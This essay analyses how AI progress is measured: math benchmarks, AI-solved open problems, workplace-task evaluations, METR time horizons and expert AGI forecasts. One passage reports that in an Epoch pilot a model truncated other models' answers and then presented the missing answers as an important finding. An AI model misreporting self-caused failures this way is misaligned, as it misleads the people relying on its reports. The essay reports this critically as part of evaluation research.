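Leech, Fraser and Grietzer recalled in *On mass-produced math* (October 2026) that only five years earlier, all AI systems had struggled with simple grade-school word problems. The 2021 paper that introduced the MATH benchmark reported a score of 6.9% for its best model, compared with 40% for a computer science student and 90% for an olympiad gold medallist. Google's Minerva passed the student in 2022 with about 50%, using the most common of many answers to each problem, and OpenAI's o1 passed the medallist in September 2024 with 94.8%.

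GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 94.6% on the 2025 exam.

Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2024. Several models solved five in July 2025, which few mathematicians had expected so soon, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). If a later model solved all six, its score would not show whether it was slightly better than the 2025 models or able to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics.

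### Forty people and 23 problems

FrontierMath leaves much more room for scores to rise. Its original 300 questions ranged from upper-undergraduate level to problems that challenge winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. In 2025 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, held a competition to see how well people do on it. About 40 strong undergraduates and subject experts, in eight teams, had 4.5 hours and internet access to solve 23 questions.

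Each team solved three to six of the questions (13% to 26%), and the average was 19%. Together, the teams solved about 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, more than the average team but less than the teams combined.

Epoch AI called the "human baseline" ambiguous because neither the teams' average score nor their combined score is quite fair. The average probably understates what a well-chosen team could do, since no team had experts in all four of the advanced subjects. The combined score gives people up to eight attempts at each question, while the model had one. Epoch AI estimated human performance on these questions at 20% to 30%, between the two scores.

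Research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of the full FrontierMath benchmark. Adjusting for this raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%, and Epoch AI settled on 30% to 50% as the most informative range. But the same adjustment predicted 37% for o4-mini, which actually scored 19% on the full benchmark. If the adjustment overstated people's scores by the same factor, the human range would be about 15% to 27%.

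People might also have done better with more time. The teams had less than 12 minutes per question, although members could work in parallel, and participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite question. On the other hand, Epoch AI had picked questions that suited the participants' knowledge, and it thought AI was very likely already superhuman on the full benchmark if breadth of knowledge counted.

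Epoch AI expected models to clearly pass the 30% to 50% range by the end of 2025. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro set a record of 50% on the main set, so models reached the top of the range a few months late.

By then attention had moved to Tier 4, a harder set Epoch AI added in July 2025. The table combines the launch score with results from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which rounds the last score to 98%.

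| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Odds of solving a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | about 5% | 1 to 19 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 1 to 7 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 3 to 5 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 to 1 |

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and could see 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions. This doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the ones Epoch AI had kept back. Epoch AI also revised the test before the last score, releasing a version with 43 Tier 4 problems in June 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru. Even if GPT-5.4 Pro had failed all five missing problems, leaving them out would raise its score only to 42%.

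Somebody has already solved every FrontierMath problem, so researchers need open problems to measure progress beyond what people already know.

### Thirty-two of the top hundred

For years, AI had made almost no discoveries to count. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked that, as far as Patel knew, language models had not made any new discoveries. That October OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but these solutions were already in the literature. In January 2026 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI that the open problems AI had solved so far were about as hard as easy or medium International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

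Even in August 2026, the evidence that AI had accelerated discovery looked limited. *Q* (2026), a note on how much discovery has accelerated, checked five well-known lists of open problems and found only three problems that AI had helped to solve that year, which it called weak evidence of acceleration. Understanding AI counted three solutions among the 50 unsolved problems in a separate Epoch AI benchmark.

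On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) measured the jump using the 100 problems mentioned most often in the titles and abstracts of papers in zbMATH Open, the main index of mathematical literature. Of these, 32 were resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four, set in 1984 and matched in 2008.

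| Rank by mentions | Resolved 1975–2025 | Resolved since May 2026 | Speed-up in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47 times |

### What could inflate the count?

Ranking by mentions measures how much mathematicians write about a problem, which may have little to do with how hard it is. It favours problems with a recognisable name and those in fields with many papers. In Binder's historical figures, people solved about 1% of problems a year at every level of the list, which suggests that rank is a poor guide to difficulty.

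The ranking could also miss old problems whose names fell out of use after someone solved them. That would make the estimated historical rate too low and the speed-up too large. But the list would have to be missing four out of every five past solutions to reduce a 50-fold speed-up to a tenfold one.

A different ranking also shows a leap. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) orders problems by importance, as judged by language models comparing them in pairs. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release alone included proofs for 90 of the 500. Relying on AI judgment is a weakness, but this ranking doesn't depend on counting papers.

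The number of problems attempted matters more for the headline total of 372. The model solved or made progress on about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it. It fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems it tried. At that rate, it would have fully solved two or three problems out of 40. Almost every result came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), so trying thousands was easy.

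Binder's top 100 is less exposed to this problem, because nobody can add obscure conjectures to raise the share solved. Companies can still make many more attempts at each famous problem than people could. The six-month window also begins when the solutions started to arrive, which inflates the yearly rate. But even if 32 were the total for all of 2026, it would be eight times the old record.

Whether AI gets credit for solving a problem depends on the rules. Until September 2026, according to its *FrontierMath* page on open problems, Epoch AI counted a problem as solved by AI only if the AI had worked autonomously, and it credited joint work to people. It then introduced a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was instrumental. Earlier, in March, it had removed a problem for which an AI had generated a solution, after deciding that no solution to it would be publishable in its own right.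 Dropping problems in this way will make AI's record look worse than it is.

The dates when problems are recorded as solved can also be misleading. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the status of 111 Erdős problems changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but people had solved some of them years earlier. Using those changes as the human baseline would overestimate how fast mathematicians were solving problems before AI was involved.

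### Why the record gave so little warning

In July 2025 the best models could solve five of six olympiad problems, about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4 problems and no famous open problem. A forecaster who followed only open problems had no trend to extend, because a model scores zero on them until it solves one that no person has solved. Nobody can calculate a normalised score either, because people and the first model both score zero.

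Suppose a model's odds of solving a famous problem start at one in 100,000 and grow tenfold every six months. On a list of 100 problems, the expected number of solutions is 0.001 at the start, then 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 9. The recorded counts would probably be 0, 0, 0, 1 and 9, even though the odds grew steadily throughout the two years.

Seeing no solutions on such a list rules out a success rate above about 3% with 95% confidence, but it can't distinguish 3% from 0.001%. At this rate of growth, going from 0.001% to 3% would take about 21 months.

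The jump is sharper because mathematicians have already solved the problems within their reach. This leaves a backlog, built up over decades, of problems just beyond what people have managed. The first models to pass that level can work through much of the backlog at once.

Partial results sometimes give warning of a full proof, but for the Riemann hypothesis the warning came only six weeks ahead. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are spaced. It says that all the zeros still in question lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. Mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver of the strip until OpenAI's October release, which ruled them out in a quarter of it. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens said he had thought this result was "complete science fiction". By early December,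 *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) listed the generalised Riemann hypothesis among AI's results.

### Forecasts by people watching different bars

Litt's forecasts show that a bad prediction could look reasonable. In July 2025, just after the IMO results, he asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The proof came 16 months later. In the January 2026 interview, he gave a 15% chance that anyone would prove the hypothesis within ten years. He expected at most one of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems to be solved in that time, and none by AI working autonomously.

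These numbers are close to what the history of open problems implies. At Binder's rate of 1% a year, a given problem has about a 10% chance of being solved within ten years, and six problems would yield 0.6 solutions on average. Litt was slightly more optimistic about the Riemann hypothesis. Events with a 15% chance do happen, and Alpöge's involvement means the proof does not strictly refute the prediction about autonomous AI. But the historical rate measured how often people solved open problems, so it could not show how close machines were to solving them.

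In the same interview, one of the Epoch AI researchers extrapolated the FrontierMath trend and suggested that models would probably saturate the benchmark by the end of the following year. Litt replied that saturating it was not relevant to the kind of mathematics they were discussing, an open-ended search for interesting new examples. GPT-6 Astra saturated the benchmark's hardest tier in September 2026, before the date the researcher had suggested.

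Progress on FrontierMath was also hard to forecast. In 2024 Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, expected its hardest problems to resist AI for several years at least. Tier 4, which is harder than anything in the original set, resisted AI for only 14 months.

In March 2025 Litt had also bet Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of an AI training company, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the year's best at a cost comparable to that of human experts. He gave odds of 3 to 1, which implied a 25% chance that it would. Besiroglu (2025) set up a prediction market on the bet, *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, which stood at 63% in October 2025. By December it had fallen to 56%, according to a later copy of the page. In February 2026, months before the leap, Litt wrote that he now expected to lose (Marginal Revolution, *Daniel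 Litt on AI and Math*, 2026).

The Algorithmic Bridge lists several AI results from the summer of 2026, including a disproof of the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture on 30 July and ten results from OpenAI on 1 August. Yet on 28 August Schneier and Rafi (2026), in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, wrote that models were "nowhere near as capable" as experienced academic mathematicians. OpenAI's 372 results followed less than six weeks later.

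Others extrapolated too boldly from the same few weeks. In August the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that by the end of the year at least a million conjectures would be proved and about 99% of current questions solved. By early December about a third of Binder's top 300 had been solved, which is extraordinary but far below 99%.

### Did mathematical ability also improve faster?

Binder's speed-ups compare AI with the historical pace of human mathematicians, so they don't show whether AI itself was improving faster in 2026 than before. Tier 4 scores are better evidence on that question because they were already rising before the leap.

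From July 2025 to March 2026, the odds of solving a Tier 4 problem grew about 11-fold, or 36% a month. Over the next six months they grew 67-fold, doubling every month. The last score is close to the ceiling, where a single problem can change the odds a lot. But if GPT-6 Astra had missed three problems instead of one, the odds would still have grown by about 66% a month, so progress on this kind of mathematics probably did speed up.

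Ability may have risen less abruptly than the count of solved problems. METR's success curve gives a rough idea of how many solutions to expect without a jump. Binder uses the effort behind a typical paper, 0.37 years of full-time research or about 740 working hours, as a low estimate of how long one of the solved problems would take a person. With a 40-hour time horizon and the typical slope in METR's 2025 data, a model would succeed on about 7.5% of tasks that long. OpenAI's success rate in October was between 6% and 9%, depending on whether partial solutions count.

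The close match is partly luck, since METR's curve comes mostly from software tasks and OpenAI used an unreleased model. Still, it shows that a company can get hundreds of solutions by trying a model on thousands of problems of this size, even if the model fails at most of them.

Solutions to the most famous problems are harder to explain this way. Andrew Wiles spent seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, and the same curve gives a model less than a 1% chance at a task that long. Yet models solved five of Binder's top ten problems in six months. About 100 independent attempts at each would raise the chance to roughly one half, and the companies could afford that. Binder estimates that computing cost an average of $110 for the nine ordinary solutions with data, though a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, cost about $2.7 million. However, repeated attempts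 by one model tend to fail in the same way, so a real improvement in ability seems likely here too.

The improvement extended to more than one kind of mathematics. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results in the top 300, compared with a quarter of people's over the past decade, although some mathematicians had suspected that language models were mainly good at finding counterexamples.

Outside mathematics, *Q* found no clear acceleration as of August in any of seven measures of progress in algorithms, such as the speed of training a small language model and the best known bound on the work needed to multiply large matrices. These are also human records, but a small improvement can break them, so they have no long stretch of zeros. The data end before the October results, and companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret, so this is only weak evidence against a broader speed-up.

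The count of famous solutions cannot keep growing at its recent pace for long. Of Binder's top 300 problems, 95 were solved in about six months, and at that rate the other 205 would last about 13 more months. Mathematicians can always pose new questions, but Tao (2026) argues that good ones are scarce. Anyone can ask for the 10^10^10th digit of pi, but the answer would teach mathematicians very little.

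## Does beating experts on tests mean matching people at work?

A conjecture specifies exactly what a solution has to show, and a computer can often check the proof. Most jobs are less clearly defined. A competent employee has to find out what the client wants, know which data to trust, and notice when a result looks wrong. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defined as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. Mollick noted that this definition leaves out most jobs, where computer work is only one task among many.

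### Blind comparisons with professionals

In OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience produce real deliverables, and a model gets the same assignments. Other experts compare the work without knowing which came from the model. In the first results, from autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

That is slightly further from parity than it looks, because ties count in the model's favour. If two equally good professionals tied in 10% of comparisons, each would win 45% and so "win or tie" 55%. If a tie counted as half a win, as in chess, each would score 50%.

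A win rate against professionals must also flatten as it approaches 100%, as it does in chess. If a model's odds of winning or tying doubled every six months, 47.6% would become 65%, 78%, 88%, 94% and 97% over two and a half years. The six-month gain would shrink from 17 points to 3, even though the model was improving at a constant rate. Grading mistakes can also lower the maximum win rate. If graders preferred the worse deliverable 10% of the time, a model that was always better would win only 90% of comparisons.

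A stronger human opponent would leave models more room to improve before they reached the maximum score. For example, a model that beats a single professional 80% of the time wins four times for every loss. If it competed against five such professionals at once, and was still four times as likely as each of them to produce the best deliverable, it would come first only 44% of the time.

The mix of occupations matters too. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval and similar benchmarks for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. This selection is reasonable for tracking frontier models, but less useful for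 measuring how much of the economy's work they can do.

### Would an employer accept the work?

A model's document can be better than a professional's and still be one an employer would send back. Epoch AI therefore tested models on its own staff's work, using the standards it applies to employees. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders checked each result against a rubric listing the requirements.

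*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would automate a task only if a model met all of its requirements, and it would have rejected or revised every one of these results had they come from an employee. In November, Hong tested again, with six models including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and none met the employee standard.

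The failures show what the standard adds to an ordinary test. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' answers so tightly that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a cluttered graph, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean one. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

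A score of 65% doesn't mean that models are 65% of the way to doing the job, since they may be meeting the easier requirements first. The number of acceptable results could also rise much more abruptly than the average score, as with all-or-nothing marking. If a task has ten independent requirements, a model with a 65% chance of meeting each one would meet all ten about 1% of the time, and a model with a 90% chance would do so about 35% of the time. Most of the progress towards automation would then come after the average score passed 90%.

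Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If the chart had stayed as a twelfth task with a score of 100%, and all tasks counted equally, the average would have been 68%. Dropping tasks that models can do keeps the test useful for finding their weaknesses, but it hides some of their progress.

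### Tasks without an answer key

In METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments and designed no evaluations that METR's staff found useful. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

These results are compatible if a design can meet a minimum standard without being something METR would use. The verbal ratings show that models have improved, but not by how much, since nobody knows how far apart the two levels are. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

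Another approach is to measure how often a model agrees with experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had AI safety researchers compare pairs of research proposals, then asked models which proposal in each pair was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' verdicts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%, so the model covered 37% of the distance from chance to the human level. The test has only 92 pairs, so the standard error on the model's score is about five points, and the model may be only slightly better than guessing.

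The human figure would probably be lower on ordinary proposals, because Baig and colleagues let researchers discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, then kept the pairs the researchers felt strongly about. As with GPQA, selecting questions this way makes people look more consistent. The selection was still sensible, because where experts disagree there may be no right answer.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test closer to a researcher's whole job. The researchers behind two unpublished AI papers wrote down their main research questions, and a team led from Princeton gave these to AI agents. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to write their own papers, which the original researchers then reviewed.

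The authors rejected both. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but soon abandoned them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. When their own automated reviews found problems, they mostly added caveats instead of changing course. Both agents left more than half of their API budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But a lack of resources is unlikely to explain the result, because the agents left so much unused.

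### TasteVal, with the best expert or an average one

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that the best model outperformed human experts at choosing experiments and interpreting their results, which is one part of research. TasteVal has eight machine-learning tasks. The tested model proposes each experiment, and a second AI system writes the code and runs it, which separates judgment about experiments from programming skill. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

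The benchmark has two baselines. One is a naive entry, a deliberately weak solution that any serious attempt should beat, and the other is the best human attempt on each task. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, with at least two per task, who worked under the same limits as the models and with the same AI programmer. Scores are normalised so that the naive entry gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

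The table shows an invented task with two experts, and how the results would read if their average defined human level instead.

| Entry | Raw score | Against the best expert | Against the average expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive entry | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 50 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Weaker expert | 60 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Model B | 80 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Better expert | 100 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Model C | 120 | 1.25 | 1.67 |

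Switching to the average expert multiplies every score by 1.33. Model B goes from being clearly below human level to matching it, but its performance is still twice that of Model A. The doubling time would therefore stay the same. This would hold across all eight tasks even if the experts differed more on some than on others, because TasteVal combines tasks with a geometric mean, which turns the separate factors into one factor for every model. (The exceptions are models that score no better than the naive entry on a task, or that skip one.)

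Jaffe and Sherburn find that performance has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. At that rate, a factor of 1.33 would bring parity with people about six months earlier.

On this measure, the choice of naive entry, which is deliberately weak, affects the growth rate more than the choice of human expert does. If the naive entry scored 40 instead of 20, Model A's performance relative to the best expert would be 0.17 and Model B's would be 0.67. The step from A to B would then be a fourfold increase instead of a twofold one, or two doublings instead of one.

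TasteVal's headline metric, the compute multiplier, measures how much less computing a model needs than the expert to reach the same score. If the two runs end with different scores, the comparison uses the lower one. A model that needs 20 hours to reach the expert's 40-hour result has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per attempt.

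This multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But performance, measured on the same runs, has not accelerated over that period.

Diminishing returns could explain part of the difference. Suppose the expert reaches 95% of their final performance after 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that takes 40 hours to reach the 95% mark has a multiplier of 0.5. If its successor gains the last 5% in the same 40 hours, the multiplier doubles to 1. Earlier in the run, when the expert is improving faster, doubling the multiplier would take a much larger gain in performance. Models can therefore seem to accelerate on this measure as they approach the flat part of the expert's curve.

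Using an average expert as the reference point would change the compute multiplier less predictably. For example, one model might reach the best expert's result in 20 hours and an average expert's in 10, while a newer model takes 10 hours and 8 hours, respectively. The multiplier would then double from 2 to 4 against the best expert, but rise only 25%, from 4 to 5, against the average one.

Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and convert the results into human units with a single factor. Using an average expert as the reference point would therefore raise all those models' multipliers by the same proportion, but it could change the trend between them and older models. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that using different experts could change the doubling time.

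Opus 5.5 would look even better against an average expert, so there is a good case for calling it superhuman on these eight tasks. But the tasks give quick, clear feedback, and each starts with a fixed problem. The agents in the Princeton study failed at the parts of research that TasteVal leaves out or makes easier, such as deciding when to give up on a question.

### Inside OpenAI

AI companies can also observe their own staff using the models. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that, in the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

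OpenAI followed this with more data on 18 November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) puts agents' success rate at 46% on delegated research tasks that would take people two to four hours. Success varied widely by kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models.

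These figures look very poor beside METR's time horizons, which had reached about a working week by November. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that they contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. He compares the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. For the same models, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google.

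Naam also compares OpenAI's figure with an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September, which is 133 times as long. This implies that OpenAI's 80% horizon was about 12 minutes. If the 33-fold comparison uses the same figure, the matching METR-style horizon is about 6.6 hours. The ratio then rises from 33 to 133 because one side of the comparison uses a stronger model, not because the gap between tests and work is larger.

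Naam's claim that the gap is growing rests on a second finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

### Are the two horizons comparable?

Naam estimates the METR side of the comparison by converting each model's ECI score into a time horizon, so the result depends on the ECI as well as on METR's tasks. Any error in that conversion would affect the reported gap.

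METR and OpenAI also judge success differently. METR mostly uses programs to score attempts at tasks chosen in advance. In the method OpenAI described in September, an AI system reads records of real work, judges whether the agent succeeded and estimates how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes, which could raise or lower the success rate. People helped its agents on some tasks, which makes the agents look better than they would alone, and correcting for this would widen Naam's gap.

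Human working time probably differs too. METR timed people who had never seen the project. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, these people often spent a quarter to three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers who already know the code, the estimated time for the same job will be shorter. METR's maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast as its contractors, and a difference of that size would reduce a 33-fold gap to about 2- to 7-fold.

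The 80% threshold makes the comparison especially sensitive to tasks that agents fail for reasons unrelated to the tasks' length. A researcher may ask for something impossible or leave out information the agent needs. (Naam lists impossible tasks among critics' objections.) If one task in eight had such a flaw and could not be completed, an agent would have to complete 91% of the others to reach 80% overall.

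If one task in eight failed regardless of length, the 80% horizon would be about a third as long, but the 50% horizon would be only 28% shorter, assuming the slope typical of METR's 2025 models. This would also reconcile OpenAI's two figures. A success rate of 46% on tasks of about 2.8 hours, the middle of the two-to-four-hour range, would normally imply an 80% horizon of 28 minutes. With one task in eight failing regardless of length, the same calculation gives 12 minutes, which matches the figure implied by Naam. That doesn't prove that one task in eight is impossible, but it shows that a small share of impossible tasks is enough to produce a very short 80% horizon.

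People have short horizons by this standard as well. When failed attempts count, the success curve fitted to METR's baseliners falls to 80% for tasks of about eight minutes, even though professional programmers can do longer jobs. To compare agents with employees, OpenAI would need to know how often its researchers succeed at the same requests without AI.

The internal horizon may have grown slowly because researchers changed what they delegate. Suppose agents improve from 70% to 85% on easy three-hour tasks and from 20% to 40% on hard ones. If hard tasks meanwhile grow from a fifth of the total to three-fifths, the overall success rate falls from 60% to 58%. OpenAI said in September that its researchers were handing over more high-level and longer tasks. It also said that success rates had generally risen from January to July at several task lengths, so the change in tasks had not cancelled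 out all the improvement.

Different human times and a modest share of impossible tasks could account for all of Naam's 33-fold gap, though nobody has measured either for OpenAI's data. The gap therefore doesn't show how much METR exaggerates. Naam is right, however, that a horizon of a working week doesn't mean a manager can hand over a week's work and expect it to be finished. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI acknowledged in November that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones.

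### Do tests overstate ability, or do workplaces lag?

Manual review of AI work directly supports the claim that tests overstate ability. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR gave agents 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but when METR reviewed a sample of its work, none was good enough to merge as it stood. The problems included missing tests, poor formatting and low overall code quality. Witkin notes that in METR's original 2025 results, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the "messier" half of the tasks, those that most resembled real work.

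These models are long out of date, and a low score on realistic tasks does not show that progress on those tasks is slow. But Epoch found a similar problem in the latest models, which can do the well-defined parts of a job and still not produce usable work.

The opposite reading is that models can already do more than workplace data show, because people need time to learn to use them and companies need time to build the right tools. At OpenAI, the median researcher used coding agents only modestly in January 2026, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at public prices. By then the research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. One team that helped researchers fix problems with their experiments had stopped holding office hours because so few people came. If adoption took eight months at a company that builds the tools, it may take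 much longer elsewhere.

Slow adoption cannot explain Epoch's results, because Epoch gave the tasks directly to the models. It also cannot explain the rejected research papers, although better supporting software might have helped the agents use their time and budget. It better explains low use of AI across the economy, and perhaps some failures in OpenAI's data, where researchers were still learning what to delegate and how to describe it.

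An agent can also save time well before it is reliable enough to replace anyone, even at a success rate that Epoch would count as failure. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and checking its work takes 20 minutes. A researcher who tries the agent first, and redoes the task if it fails, will spend just under two hours on average. This saves time as long as checking takes less than about 83 minutes.

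The saving for a whole job is smaller, because some of the work stays with people. If AI made 60% of a researcher's work a hundred times faster and left the rest unchanged, the researcher would finish the job only about 2.5 times as fast. AI as Normal Technology predicts that such bottlenecks will limit AI's effect on research, since agents are improving fastest where results are easy to verify. OpenAI likewise expects the least automatable tasks to take a growing share of its researchers' effort. As of August, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its agents produced.

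## Which forecasts follow from which reference point?

Forecasts also depend on whether the question is about tasks or whole jobs. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on an autumn 2023 survey by AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. The respondents' combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the 50% date was 2116.

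### An easier question with a later date

AI Impacts asked one random group of 1,714 people about tasks and another of 774 about occupations. It told both groups to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

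Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Doing every task is therefore at least as hard, so difficulty cannot explain why its forecast date is 69 years earlier. The first survey in the series, run in 2016, had a similar gap. Its forecast for every task was 2061, 45 years away, while its forecast for full automation of labour was 122 years away, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

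Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for all occupations, the occupation group had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics, where AI has since advanced quickly. Thinking about specific hard cases may have pushed the group's dates back. Some people may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or considered adoption despite instructions not to.

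The form of the question changes the forecasts even when the definition stays the same. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. On the task question, the 50% date was 34 years away when the years were fixed and 17 years away when the probabilities were fixed. The 2116 date is also far beyond the fixed years, so for the half of the occupation group asked about those years, it depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

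A 2018 survey gives cleaner evidence of how a higher reference point changes the forecast date, because the same people answered for both levels. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences what share of paid human tasks machines could do then. The median answer was 21.5%. Respondents expected machines to reach 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50, so they thought the nine percentage points from 90% to 99% would take as long as the 68.5 before them.

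A newer survey by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters, defines AGI more precisely. A system qualifies if it outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost (Lee, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, 2026). The panel's median date for AGI was 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the survey ran in April and May 2026, before most of the year's mathematical results.

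The 2050 date is three years later than the date forecast in 2023 for AI to do every task, although LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and a tenth of all other work. The two forecasts came from different panels that were asked different questions, so the later date doesn't show that experts have become more cautious.

### The level each forecaster names

Recent forecasts by individuals refer to very different levels, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses one of the lowest. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers all human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. In late November 2026, Digg reported that Legg put the chance of minimal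 AGI before 2028 at 65%.

Demis Hassabis, another of the company's founders, uses "AGI" to mean something close to Legg's full AGI. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that in October 2026 Hassabis expected a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years, by late 2028 or 2029. His proposed test is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

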